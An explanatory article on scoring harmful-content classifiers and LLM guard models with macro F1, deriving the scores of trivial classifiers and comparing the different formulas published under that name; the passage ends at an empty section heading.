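# When a trivial classifier looks competitive on macro F1 in harmful-content detection

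## How are harmful-content classifiers scored, and why with macro F1?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or safe. Social-media companies and newspapers use these programs to find hate speech, threats and insults in posts and reader comments. Guard models, a newer type, work with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They check a user's request before the language model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, presents a guard for requests, which the surrounding application can then allow, block, log or send elsewhere for review. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) adds a guard for answers.

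Researchers test a classifier on a set of texts that already have labels and count how often its output matches them. They then reduce the counts to one number so they can rank systems. In hate-speech research that number is very often macro F1, the average of scores calculated separately for each class of text. Researchers adopted it because plain accuracy is a poor measure when harmful texts are rare.

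### The counts behind the scores

Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are safe. It catches 90 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Four counts summarize its results, and the table that holds them is called the confusion matrix.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful post | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
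| Safe post | 1,980 false positives (FP) | 7,920 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | share of all posts that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all posts | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall | share of harmful posts that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
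| Miss rate | share of harmful posts that it lets through | FN / (TP + FN) | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False-alarm rate | share of safe posts that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1,980 / 9,900 = 20% |
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 2,070 = 4.3% |
| Harmful-class F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 2,170 = 0.083 |

The detector looks respectable on recall and false alarms but has very low precision because safe posts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. It flags nine tenths of the harmful posts and a fifth of the safe ones, so a moderator reviewing the flagged posts would see 22 safe ones for every harmful one.

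F1 combines precision and recall through the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the smaller of the two. The ordinary mean of 90% and 4.3% is about 47%, but the harmonic mean is 8.3%, so neither high recall nor high precision can make up for a very low value of the other. When F1 is written in counts, the formula has no TN term, so the 7,920 safe posts that the detector correctly let through have no effect on harmful-class F1.

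F1 weights precision and recall equally, which does not suit every user. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of reader comments on German newspaper sites, the moderators wanted as few misses as possible and could tolerate extra false alarms, because people review all the comments anyway.

The safe class can also have an F1 score. True negatives then replace true positives, and false positives and false negatives swap roles, which leaves their sum unchanged, so the score is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 15,840 / 17,830 = 0.888. The detector's two-class macro F1 is the plain mean of the two class scores, (0.083 + 0.888) / 2 = 0.486.

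### Why researchers gave up accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, here 8,010 out of 10,000, or 80.1%. A program that labels every post safe scores 99% on the same posts, almost nineteen points higher, even though it finds no harmful posts and the classifier finds nine in ten.

In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, Wang and Chang (2022) tested whether GPT-2, an early language model, could recognise toxic social-media posts from a written instruction alone, without training on labelled examples. They noted that some models always predict the same label, and that if this is the majority label, accuracy can reach 70% without being meaningful. They therefore reported F1 for each class and the macro average instead of accuracy.

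Hate-speech researchers had by then debated how to combine F1 scores across classes. Micro averaging pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and computes a single F1 from the totals. Macro averaging computes F1 for each class and takes the plain mean. In *Hate Speech Detection*, Zhang and Luo (2018) found that most of the existing studies they reviewed reported micro averages.

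Micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has one true class and receives one prediction, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves. In the example, the pooled true positives are 90 + 7,920 = 8,010. Each of the 1,990 mistakes counts once as a false positive for the class the detector chose and once as a false negative for the class it should have chosen. Micro F1 is therefore (2 × 8,010) / (2 × 8,010 + 1,990 + 1,990) = 0.801, the same as the accuracy. Micro F1 therefore has the same problems as accuracy on rare classes.

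Zhang and Luo collected seven public sets of English tweets, in which 5.8% to 31.6% of the tweets were hateful. On the set with 5.8%, which has 24,783 tweets, their best neural network had a micro F1 of 0.94 but a macro F1 of 0.64, the average of its F1 on non-hateful tweets (0.97) and hateful ones (0.30). Labeling every tweet "not hate" would also have given a micro F1 of 0.94, since 94.2% of the tweets were not hateful.

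Micro averaging also hid differences between systems. On one set of about 6,600 tweets, 1.4% of them racist and 13.9% sexist, the new network beat the best earlier method by one point of micro F1, five points of macro F1, and eight points when Zhang and Luo averaged over the hateful classes alone. They argued that these gaps matter because companies need to find hateful posts and police may need them as evidence, so a score that mostly reflects success on harmless tweets is of little use to most users.

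Wang and Chang also argued against a compromise, weighted F1, which multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the data. They warned that a strong result on the dominant class could obscure a weak one on the other. This happens in the running example, where weighted F1 is 0.88, nearly all of it from the safe class, while two-class macro F1 is 0.486.

Later papers repeat this reasoning, mostly in a sentence. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) adopts macro F1 because the majority class tends to dominate accuracy. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) uses it because it treats both classes fairly under imbalance, but also tracks the share of items that a model labels harmful, which would reveal a model that flags nearly everything.

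However, class imbalance alone does not determine which average to use. *Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites unbalanced test sets as a reason for *micro* averaging, because it takes class frequencies into account. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a comparison of guard systems, prefers weighted F1 because most real requests are benign and blocking too many of them makes a product unpleasant to use. Both positions are coherent. They differ from Zhang and Luo's on whether the common class should count for more, and class proportions alone don't determine whether it should. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (2022) takes a similar view, that no standard measure exists for imbalanced data and that which classes matter may depend on what the classifier is for.

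Competition organisers seldom explain the measure they use. Opitz read the overview papers of 42 classification contests from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, and found that macro F1 was the most common measure. Nearly three quarters of the papers gave no argument for their measure or only a stock phrase about standard practice, and about 11% gave an argument that Opitz considers sensible. Fewer than a quarter included a formula.

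### Three averages under one name

The missing formulas matter because "macro F1" now names at least three different calculations in work on harmful content.

**Two-class macro F1** is the mean of the harmful-class F1 and the safe-class F1. In the example, it is 0.486. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper from a contest on telling hate speech from slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, gives the same formula. The safe-class F1 has half the weight in this mean, however common or rare safe items are.

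**Category-averaged F1** is the mean of the separate F1 scores for several types of harm. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) includes a table of F1 scores for Llama Guard 3, a guard model with eight billion parameters, on seven harm categories. The scores fall between 0.384 and 0.775, and their mean, 0.556, is the model's macro F1.

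A model's category-averaged F1 can be very different from its F1 for detecting harm at all. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine data sets using a single list of 15 harm categories. On their test data, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B had a harmful-class F1 of 80.2 out of 100 but a category-averaged F1 of 26.6. It could usually tell that something was unsafe but rarely assigned it the correct category from the list. Training on that list raised the two scores to 91.3 and 70.5. Mo and colleagues compute the category scores on unsafe items only, so false alarms on safe conversations do not affect them.

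Some contests mix categories of harm with a "none of these" class. GermEval 2026, a competition on German tweets from a right-wing extremist network, has a subtask on violence with six labels, one of which marks tweets with no violent content. According to Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, that label covers 15,901 of the 16,431 training tweets, and glorification of violence covers 27. Each label counts for one sixth of the macro F1, so if the 4,108 test tweets have the same mix, a sixth of every team's score depends on about seven tweets that glorify violence. Steigerwald and colleagues won the subtask with a macro F1 of 54.84, using a system built around the fact that the rare classes decide the ranking. ArGuard, a contest on harmful Arabic prompts, also ranks teams by macro F1, over seven categories, and *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*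 (2026) gives the usual justification that equal weights suit imbalanced classes.

**Benchmark-averaged F1** is the mean of harmful-class F1 over several test sets, and it is usually the headline number for guard models. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a "Macro-F1 across benchmarks" of 90.9 for its smaller model, which is the average of seven harmful-prompt F1 scores, one per test set, ranging from 83.5 to 100. The average includes no safe-class F1, so safe prompts affect it only through false alarms. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security filter for language models, also uses "macro" for F1 computed within each of 16 data sets and then averaged, and uses "micro" for F1 computed after pooling the data sets into one confusion matrix.

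The same scores can appear under different metric names. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes all its benchmark results as macro-averaged F1, which a reader would take to mean the two-class average within each test set. Yet its scores for six rival guard models on the five prompt test sets match, to the decimal, those that *HaloGuard 1.0* lists as plain F1 for harmful prompts, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. The overall averages also depend on the choice of test sets. LlamaGuard4 averages 82.5 over the five sets in *GLiGuard* and 75.9 over the seven in *HaloGuard 1.0*, although its scores on the shared sets are identical.

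The name "macro F1" is also used for the harmonic mean of class-averaged precision and class-averaged recall. *Case as Judge* (2026) explicitly excludes that formula and defines macro F1 as the average of the per-class F1 scores.

### Classifiers that never read the content

A trivial classifier is one whose output does not depend on the text. It might label everything safe, label everything harmful, or flag a fixed share of items at random. The counts below are for the 10,000 posts, with the random flagger set to mark 20%. Its counts are averages over many runs.

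| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 90 | 10 | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Always-safe | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Always-harmful | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Random flagging at 20% | 20 | 80 | 1,980 | 7,920 |

The detector and the random flagger raise the same number of false alarms, but the detector finds 90 harmful posts and the random flagger finds only 20. Anyone choosing a tool for a moderation team would see the difference, and would not pay for either constant classifier.

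Opitz considers it desirable for a measure to have a known ceiling on the score of any random classifier, so that readers can tell skill from luck. Researchers adopted macro F1 because a program can score well on accuracy by repeating the majority label. Whether macro F1 prevents this, and how far a working detector scores above the three trivial classifiers, depends on which of the averages is used and how rare the harmful items are.

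## What macro F1 does a classifier get if it never looks at the content?

A trivial classifier, one that never looks at the content, gets a two-class macro F1 of at most 0.5 on average. Its average score depends only on the prevalence π and the share of posts it flags, q, so the bound can be proved for every test set with a few lines of algebra. An always-safe classifier has q = 0, and an always-harmful one has q = 1.

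### Always-safe and always-harmful

The algebra is simpler with shares of all posts in place of counts. A program that labels every post safe has no true positives and no false positives. Its false negatives are π and its true negatives are 1 − π. Its harmful-class F1 is therefore 0 / π = 0, its safe-class F1 is 2(1 − π) / (2(1 − π) + π) = 2(1 − π) / (2 − π), and the mean of the two is

macro F1 of always-safe = (1 − π) / (2 − π).

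On 10,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that labels every post safe gets a macro F1 of 0.99 / 1.99 = 0.497. This is the average of its F1 of 0.995 on the safe class and 0 on the harmful class.

The harmful class's F1 of 0 depends on which formula is used. A program that flags nothing has a precision of 0 / 0, so the harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that the formula based on counts, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is still defined, and here it equals 0. An evaluation script that dropped the undefined class and averaged the rest would report 0.995 for the same output.

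Always-harmful reverses the roles. Its true positives are π, its false positives are 1 − π, and it has no negatives of either kind. Harmful-class F1 is 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π), safe-class F1 is 0, and

macro F1 of always-harmful = π / (1 + π).

On the 10,000 posts this comes to 0.0099. Neither program looks at the content of the posts, but one scores fifty times as high as the other because it predicts the common class.

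Both formulas are the same expression, m / (1 + m), where m is the share of posts in the class that the program always names. One can therefore calculate a test set's class balance from a published baseline. *The 2025 PNPL Competition* (2025), about a contest on detecting speech from brain recordings, gives 45.3% as the macro F1 of always predicting the most frequent label. That implies m = 0.453 / 0.547, so about 83% of the labels belong to one class.

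### Flagging at random

Now let the program flag a share q of the posts, chosen at random. It catches a share q of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share q of the safe ones, so TP = πq, FP = (1 − π)q, FN = π(1 − q) and TN = (1 − π)(1 − q). The denominator of harmful-class F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the flagged posts plus the harmful posts, or q + π. This gives 2πq / (π + q) for the harmful class. *Detection of Topological Materials with Machine Learning* (2019), a physics paper, has the same expression in an appendix, and its classifier that always answers "positive" is the case q = 1. The safe class works the same way with 1 − π and 1 − q, and the mean of the two scores is

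macro F1 of random flagging = πq / (π + q) + (1 − π)(1 − q) / (2 − π − q).

Calculus will find the peak, but there is a shorter way. The harmful-class score 2πq / (π + q) is the harmonic mean of π and q. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, here (π + q) / 2, and equals it only when the two numbers are equal. The safe-class score is the harmonic mean of 1 − π and 1 − q, so it is at most (2 − π − q) / 2. The two limits add up to 1. Macro F1 is half the sum of the two scores, so it is at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when q = π. The shortfall for any other flagging rate is

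0.5 − macro F1 = (q − π)² / (2(π + q)(2 − π − q)).

The table shows the result at five prevalences, with two fixed flagging rates for comparison.

| Classifier | π = 0.1% | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 42% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.474 | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| Always-harmful | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| Random flagging at q = π | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
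| Random flagging at q = 20% | 0.445 | 0.452 | 0.490 | 0.472 | 0.451 |
| Coin flip, q = 50% | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.405 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

A classifier that labels every post safe always scores below 0.5 on macro F1. At a prevalence of 0.1% it scores 0.4997, and for rare classes the gap from 0.5 is about a quarter of the prevalence. Its score rises as harmful posts become rarer, which is a drawback because researchers chose macro F1 precisely because harmful posts are rare. Macro F1 is still a large improvement on accuracy, which can give this classifier a score close to 1.

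To score 0.5, a program needs to know only the test set's prevalence. scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes these trivial classifiers as baselines. Its "most frequent" option is always-safe when safe posts are the majority, "stratified" is random flagging at the prevalence, and "uniform" is the coin flip. Their scores can differ a good deal, as the table shows, so a paper that reports a "random baseline" needs to state which one it means. *The 2025 PNPL Competition* puts random guessing at 50% "under balanced-class assumptions", but only the coin flip needs that assumption, because guessing in proportion to the true labels yields 50% on any mixture.

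Opitz proves that with n classes, a random classifier's macro F1 is at most 1/n, and that it reaches 1/n only when it predicts each class exactly as often as the class occurs. Some tests of hate-speech models have three classes, so the maximum is one third. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tested several current models on 1,000 posts from HateXplain, which are labeled hateful, offensive or normal. With a generic definition of hate speech, six of the models scored between 0.277 and 0.582. The lowest score, from a two-billion-parameter model, is below the maximum for random guessing. That alone does not prove that the model ignored the posts, because a model with some skill can still score below one third if it predicts the classes in very different proportions from the true ones. The same happens in the two-class case below.

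### Does the ceiling hold for every trivial classifier?

The formula for random flagging is approximate, because it treats the expected counts as if they were the actual counts, and the average of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the averages. It becomes exact if the program flags a fixed number of randomly chosen posts instead of tossing a coin for each. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) defines a family of such baselines, which label a fixed share of items, drawn at random, as positive and the rest as negative. With the number of flagged posts fixed, the denominator of each F1 is constant, so the score is linear in the number of true positives and its expected value is exactly the one in the table.

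Some programs that ignore the content are neither constant nor random, such as one that flags every seventh post or alternates between the two labels. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) covers any classifier whose output has the same distribution whatever the input, and any measure that does not depend on the order of the items. It proves that if the test items are in random order, no such classifier has a higher expected score than the best classifier that flags a fixed share of posts at random. Two-class macro F1 is a measure of this kind, so its ceiling of 0.5 applies to every classifier that never reads the content.

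Without the random order, the best "classifier" would be a fixed list of answers that happened to match the labels. Such a list always exists, and Pries and colleagues compare it to a broken clock that is right twice a day.

The ceiling applies to the average score, and a single run can exceed it. If a program flags 100 of the 10,000 posts at random, it will find one harmful post on average. Every further one adds about 0.005 to its macro F1, so it reaches 0.515 or more in roughly one run out of fifty. Luck matters far more in small test sets. With 200 posts, two of them harmful, a program that flags two at random has a 2% chance of hitting one of them, which gives it a macro F1 of 0.747. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) warn in *Never Mind the Metrics* that the uncertainty in a score depends on how many examples of each class the test contains, and that it can easily be larger than the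 differences between the classifiers being compared. Even a large test set measures recall poorly if it contains few harmful posts.

### A detector that loses to always-safe

The always-safe classifier gets a macro F1 of 0.497, higher than the 0.486 of the detector in the running example. In the next table, the detector's recall stays at 90% while its false-alarm rate falls from 20%.

| Classifier | Posts flagged | Precision | Harmful-class F1 | Safe-class F1 | Macro F1 |
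|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 0 | none | 0 | 0.995 | 0.497 |
| Detector, 20% false alarms | 2,070 | 4.3% | 0.083 | 0.888 | 0.486 |
| Detector, 10% false alarms | 1,080 | 8.3% | 0.153 | 0.947 | 0.550 |
| Detector, 1% false alarms | 189 | 47.6% | 0.623 | 0.994 | 0.809 |

Compared with always-safe, the detector with 20% false alarms gains 0.083 on the harmful class and loses 0.107 on the safe class. The gain is so small because of precision on the rare class. Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, derives precision from Bayes' theorem. With R for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, it is

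precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

In the example, πR is 0.009 and (1 − π)f is 0.198, so precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.198), or 4.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is always less than twice the smaller of the two. At this precision, harmful-class F1 therefore stays below 0.087 whatever the recall.

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes F1 in a form that separates the two kinds of error. In the notation used here it is

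harmful-class F1 = 2 / (2 + (f(1 − π)/π + miss rate) / R).

The harmful-class F1 formula multiplies the false-alarm rate by (1 − π)/π, the number of safe posts per harmful post, which is 99. For the detector, the false-alarm term is 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 and the miss term is 0.1. Perfect recall would remove only the miss term, raising harmful-class F1 from 0.083 to 0.092 and macro F1 from 0.486 to 0.490, still below the always-safe classifier. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% at the same recall would reduce the false-alarm term to 0.99 and raise macro F1 to 0.809.

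Williams (2020) remarked in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* that the way these curves change with the ratio of positive to negative cases did not seem to be well known. This change is likely to surprise people who think of a detector in terms of its recall and false-alarm rate, since neither rate changes with prevalence.

The false-alarm rate at which a detector falls level with always-safe has a simple formula. Let q now stand for the share of posts that the detector flags, q = πR + (1 − π)f. The detector's true positives are πR and its true negatives are 1 − π − q + πR, so its macro F1 is

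πR / (π + q) + (1 − π − q + πR) / (2 − π − q).

Setting this equal to (1 − π) / (2 − π) and clearing the fractions leaves

q(q + π) = 2πR(2 − π).

If the left side is larger, always-safe scores higher. With π = 0.01 and R = 0.9, the right side is 0.0358, which gives q = 0.184. The detector can therefore flag 1,843 posts before always-safe overtakes it. Of these, 90 are harmful and 1,753 are safe, or 17.7% of the 9,900 safe posts. Recall makes rather little difference to this percentage, which would be 18.6% with perfect recall and 13.2% with 50% recall. Prevalence has a much larger effect. If 10% of the posts were harmful, a detector with 90% recall could wrongly flag almost half of the safe posts (49.7%) and still match always-safe.

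Chance could not explain the gap between 0.486 and 0.497, at least on a test set of this size. On a new sample of 10,000 posts with 100 harmful ones, the detector's score would typically move by about 0.002, a fifth of the gap.

A rearrangement of the same formula shows what macro F1 is adding and subtracting:

macro F1 = 0.5 + [4π(1 − π)(R − f) − (q − π)²] / [2(π + q)(2 − π − q)].

The difference R − f measures the detector's skill, in the sense that it is zero for any program that flags harmful and safe posts at the same rate. The squared term is a penalty for flagging more or fewer posts than there are harmful ones. For the detector with 20% false alarms, the skill term is 0.028 and the penalty is 0.039, so its macro F1 is below 0.5. With 10% false alarms, the skill term is 0.032 and the penalty is 0.010, so macro F1 is above 0.5. The factor π(1 − π) shrinks the skill term when harmful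 posts are rare, but the penalty for overflagging has no such factor.

The detector's skill does raise its macro F1, since a program that flagged 2,070 posts at random would score only 0.450. The always-safe classifier scores higher than both because its flagging rate, zero, is only one percentage point below the prevalence, so it incurs almost no penalty.

A classifier that never looks at the content averages at most 0.5 on two-class macro F1 at any prevalence, so it can only compete with real systems that score near 0.5. Those systems may have little skill, or they may be skilled but flag far too much, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Zhang and Luo's best network scored 0.64 on tweets of which 5.8% were hateful, well above the 0.485 that labeling every tweet "not hate" would have scored.

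### Harmful-class F1 has no such ceiling

The limit of 0.5 applies only when the average includes the safe class. On the harmful class alone, a classifier that always predicts harmful gets an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), which keeps increasing as the prevalence π rises.

| Harmful-class F1 | π = 0.1% | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 42% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-harmful | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.592 | 0.667 |
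| Random flagging at q = π | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.420 | 0.500 |

It passes 0.5 once a third of the items are harmful. At a prevalence of 90% it is 0.947.

Flagging everything is also the best that a program without any information can do on this measure. Lipton and colleagues prove it as follows. Suppose a classifier gives every post the same score. Nothing then separates one post from another, and the only decision left is how many to flag. Let there be n posts, a of them harmful, and let the program flag c. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is a + c, which no longer depends on luck once c is fixed. Each flagged post has a probability π of being harmful, so the expected number of true positives is cπ. Expected F1 is therefore

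2cπ / (a + c).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to c is 2πa / (a + c)², which is positive as long as there is at least one harmful post. Flagging one more post therefore always raises the expected score, which reaches its maximum of 2π / (1 + π) at c = n.

When a program flags posts at random, its expected precision is π no matter how many it flags, while its expected recall grows with every flag, so flagging more posts raises its expected F1 on the harmful class. On the 10,000 posts, that F1 is 0.010 for 100 random flags, 0.018 for 1,000 and 0.020 for all 10,000. Van de Bijl and colleagues reach the same conclusion for all F-scores, including those that weight recall more or less than precision.

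The best strategy for a classifier that ignores content therefore depends on the measure. For two-class macro F1 it is to flag items at random at the rate harmful ones occur, and for harmful-class F1 it is to flag everything. Papers do not always use the stronger baseline. *MoVa* (2025), on classifying the moral values in a text, uses a random baseline that predicts the positive label as often as it occurs, and shows that this baseline's F1 equals the share of positive items. On one task, 19.23% of the items are positive, so the baseline scores 0.1923, while predicting "positive" every time would score 0.323.

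Trained models sometimes score lower than a classifier that labels everything positive. Van de Bijl and colleagues computed the always-positive F1 for eight public data sets and got values from 0.209 to 0.629. The highest was for a set of 303 heart patients, on which they trained five standard algorithms with default settings. Two of these, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, scored below the baseline. The test set had only about 30 patients, so the result is weak evidence about the two algorithms, but it shows that an ordinary-looking F1 can be lower than what a classifier gets without looking at the data.

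*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found the same thing on a benchmark much closer to content moderation. R-Judge consists of 571 records of AI agents' actions, and a model must judge whether each record is safe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 of 0.690. Five models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702, only 0.012 higher than the constant answer, even though it correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe and the constant answer gets all of them wrong.

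Two-class macro F1 clearly separates o3-mini from the constant answer. The two figures for o3-mini imply that it caught about 55% of the unsafe records, which would give it a macro F1 of about 0.74. The constant answer gets 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.345. Much of the apparent closeness between a real model and a trivial one on R-Judge comes from leaving the safe class out of the score.

Developers can end up flagging everything unintentionally, because they often choose a detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a post, by trying many and keeping the one with the best F1. If the detector's scores carry no information, then by the proof, the threshold that flags everything is the best on average. But on a small tuning set, if the highest-scoring post happens to be harmful, flagging it alone may beat flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues show that this can happen when the tuning set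 has fewer than about (1 − π) / π² items, or 9,900 at a prevalence of 1%. In their simulations with uninformative scores, the chosen thresholds moved from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing as the positive class became rarer.

Lipton and colleagues also saw the predicted behaviour in a real system that assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. They set a separate threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 over all terms. For some rare terms the model had no useful information, and the best threshold was close to zero. As a result, the system assigned "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles, and the best F1 it could get on that term was below 0.0005. A classifier for a single term would never have gone into use with such a score, but the score was easy to overlook in an average over thousands of terms, and Lipton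 and colleagues found the problem only by inspecting the predictions.

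## Can the way the average is taken reward one-sided errors?

Yes, one of the formulas that researchers call macro F1 gives high scores to classifiers whose mistakes nearly all go in one direction, such as one that misses almost every harmful post but never raises a false alarm. Averaging over categories of harm, or over parts of a data set, has other side effects, some of which favour classifiers that flag far too much.

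### The mean of F1 scores and the F1 of averages

In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) compared two formulas that papers both call macro F1. According to a Heidelberg University blog post on the work, *Macro F1 and macro F1*, they had come across a table whose macro F1 was well above the mean of the 18 class F1 scores it listed.

Write P_h and R_h for precision and recall on the harmful class, and P_s and R_s for the safe class. The two-class macro F1 used so far is the mean of the two F1 scores:

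macro F1 = P_h R_h / (P_h + R_h) + P_s R_s / (P_s + R_s).

The F1 of averages takes the means first, P̄ = (P_h + P_s) / 2 and R̄ = (R_h + R_s) / 2, and then combines them:

F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄).

Multiplying out P̄R̄ produces terms such as P_h R_s, the precision on harmful posts times the recall on safe ones. A classifier can therefore score well with high precision on one class and high recall on the other, even if neither class has both.

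Suppose a program flags only one of the 10,000 posts, correctly, and misses the other 99 harmful ones. Its precision on the harmful class is 1 and its recall is 0.01, so its harmful-class F1 is 2/101, or 0.020. On the safe class its precision is 9,900/9,999 and its recall is 1, for an F1 of 0.995. Two-class macro F1 is the mean of the two F1 scores, 0.507. The F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of mean precision (0.995) and mean recall (0.505), which is 0.670.

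The always-safe classifier scores 0.497 on both formulas. One correct flag adds 0.01 to macro F1 and 0.17 to the F1 of averages. Nearly all of the larger increase comes from precision on the harmful class, which is 0 by convention when the classifier never predicts that class and becomes 1 with the first correct flag.

| Classifier | Harmful posts caught | Safe posts flagged | Two-class macro F1 | F1 of averages |
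|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-safe | 0 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| One correct flag | 1 | 0 | 0.507 | 0.670 |
| Random flagging at 20% | 20 | 1,980 | 0.452 | 0.500 |
| Detector, 20% false alarms | 90 | 1,980 | 0.486 | 0.646 |
| Detector, 10% false alarms | 90 | 990 | 0.550 | 0.676 |
| Detector, 1% false alarms | 90 | 99 | 0.809 | 0.829 |
| Flags all but one safe post | 100 | 9,899 | 0.010 | 0.503 |
| Always-harmful | 100 | 9,900 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

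By the F1 of averages, the program that flags only one post, correctly, scores higher than a detector that finds 90 harmful posts but wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and almost as high as one that wrongly flags 10%. A program that flags everything except one safe post scores 0.503, but flagging that post too would lower its score to 0.010.

One advantage of the F1 of averages is its fixed chance level. If a program flags posts at random at a rate q, mean precision is (π + 1 − π) / 2 and mean recall is (q + 1 − q) / 2, so the score computed from expected counts is exactly 0.5 at any prevalence π and any flagging rate. Under two-class macro F1, the same calculation gives at most 0.5. Opitz counts the fixed chance level in favour of the F1 of averages but finds the measure hard to interpret, and it does not break down into one contribution per class. It is also more sensitive to luck, since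 a program that flags one post at random has a one in a hundred chance of scoring 0.670.

### When the two scores differ

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is at least as high as the mean of the class F1 scores for every confusion matrix. This follows because the harmonic mean is a concave function of precision and recall, and the value of a concave function at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points.

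The two scores are equal only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every class. Precision is the number of correct predictions of a class divided by the number of times the classifier predicts that class, and recall is the same number divided by the number of items in the class. Their ratio is therefore the number of items in the class divided by the number of predictions of it. Across all classes, there are as many predictions as items, so the ratio can be the same for every class only if it is 1.

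Opitz and Burst show that the F1 of averages is higher than the averaged F1 exactly when some class has unequal precision and recall. In that case, at least one class has precision above recall, meaning the classifier predicts it too rarely, and at least one other has precision below recall, meaning the classifier predicts it too often.

The condition has one exception. The always-safe classifier has unequal precision (0.99) and recall (1) on the safe class, yet both formulas give it 0.497. Opitz and Burst set precision and recall to 0 for a class that the classifier never predicts, which leaves no ratio to compare for that class. The condition holds as long as the classifier gets at least one item of every class right.

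With two classes, their formula for the gap becomes

gap = (P_h R_s − P_s R_h)² / [(P_h + R_h)(P_s + R_s)(P_h + R_h + P_s + R_s)],

which is 0.163 for the program with one correct flag. The gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of classes n is even, and to 0.5 − 1/(2n²) when it is odd, or 0.444 for three classes.

Opitz and Burst give an extreme example, a classifier that gets 200 items right and 10,000 wrong. All the errors are in the same direction, with items of one class put in the other. Each class has an F1 of 0.020, so the mean of the two is also 0.020, but the F1 of averages is 0.505. If the 10,000 errors are split evenly between the two directions, both formulas give 0.020, so the high score comes only from the errors being one-sided.

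The choice of formula can also change which classifier scores higher. In an example from Opitz and Burst, 10 of 30 items belong to the smaller class. One classifier assigns 15 items to that class, 5 of them correctly. Another assigns only 2, 1 of them correctly. The second classifier scores slightly lower on the mean of class F1 scores (0.48 against 0.49) but clearly higher on the F1 of averages (0.55 against 0.50).

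Such reversals can occur even when classes are the same size. The Heidelberg post compares two classifiers on three classes of 10,000 items each. Both classify 12,000 items correctly, but the one that puts 24,000 items in the middle class has the lower mean F1 (0.36 against 0.40) and the higher F1 of averages (0.47 against 0.41).

Opitz and Burst also simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items, split 95% to 5%, and classified the items by coin flip. The mean of class F1 scores never exceeded about 0.41, while the F1 of averages reached about 0.56. The typical gap was 0.13, which agrees with the formula for random flagging in the previous section. For classifiers with real skill and less lopsided errors, the gap was at most about 0.02, so the choice of formula hardly matters for them. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of class F1 scores and ask that papers at least state which formula they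 use.

### Two competitions ranked by the F1 of averages

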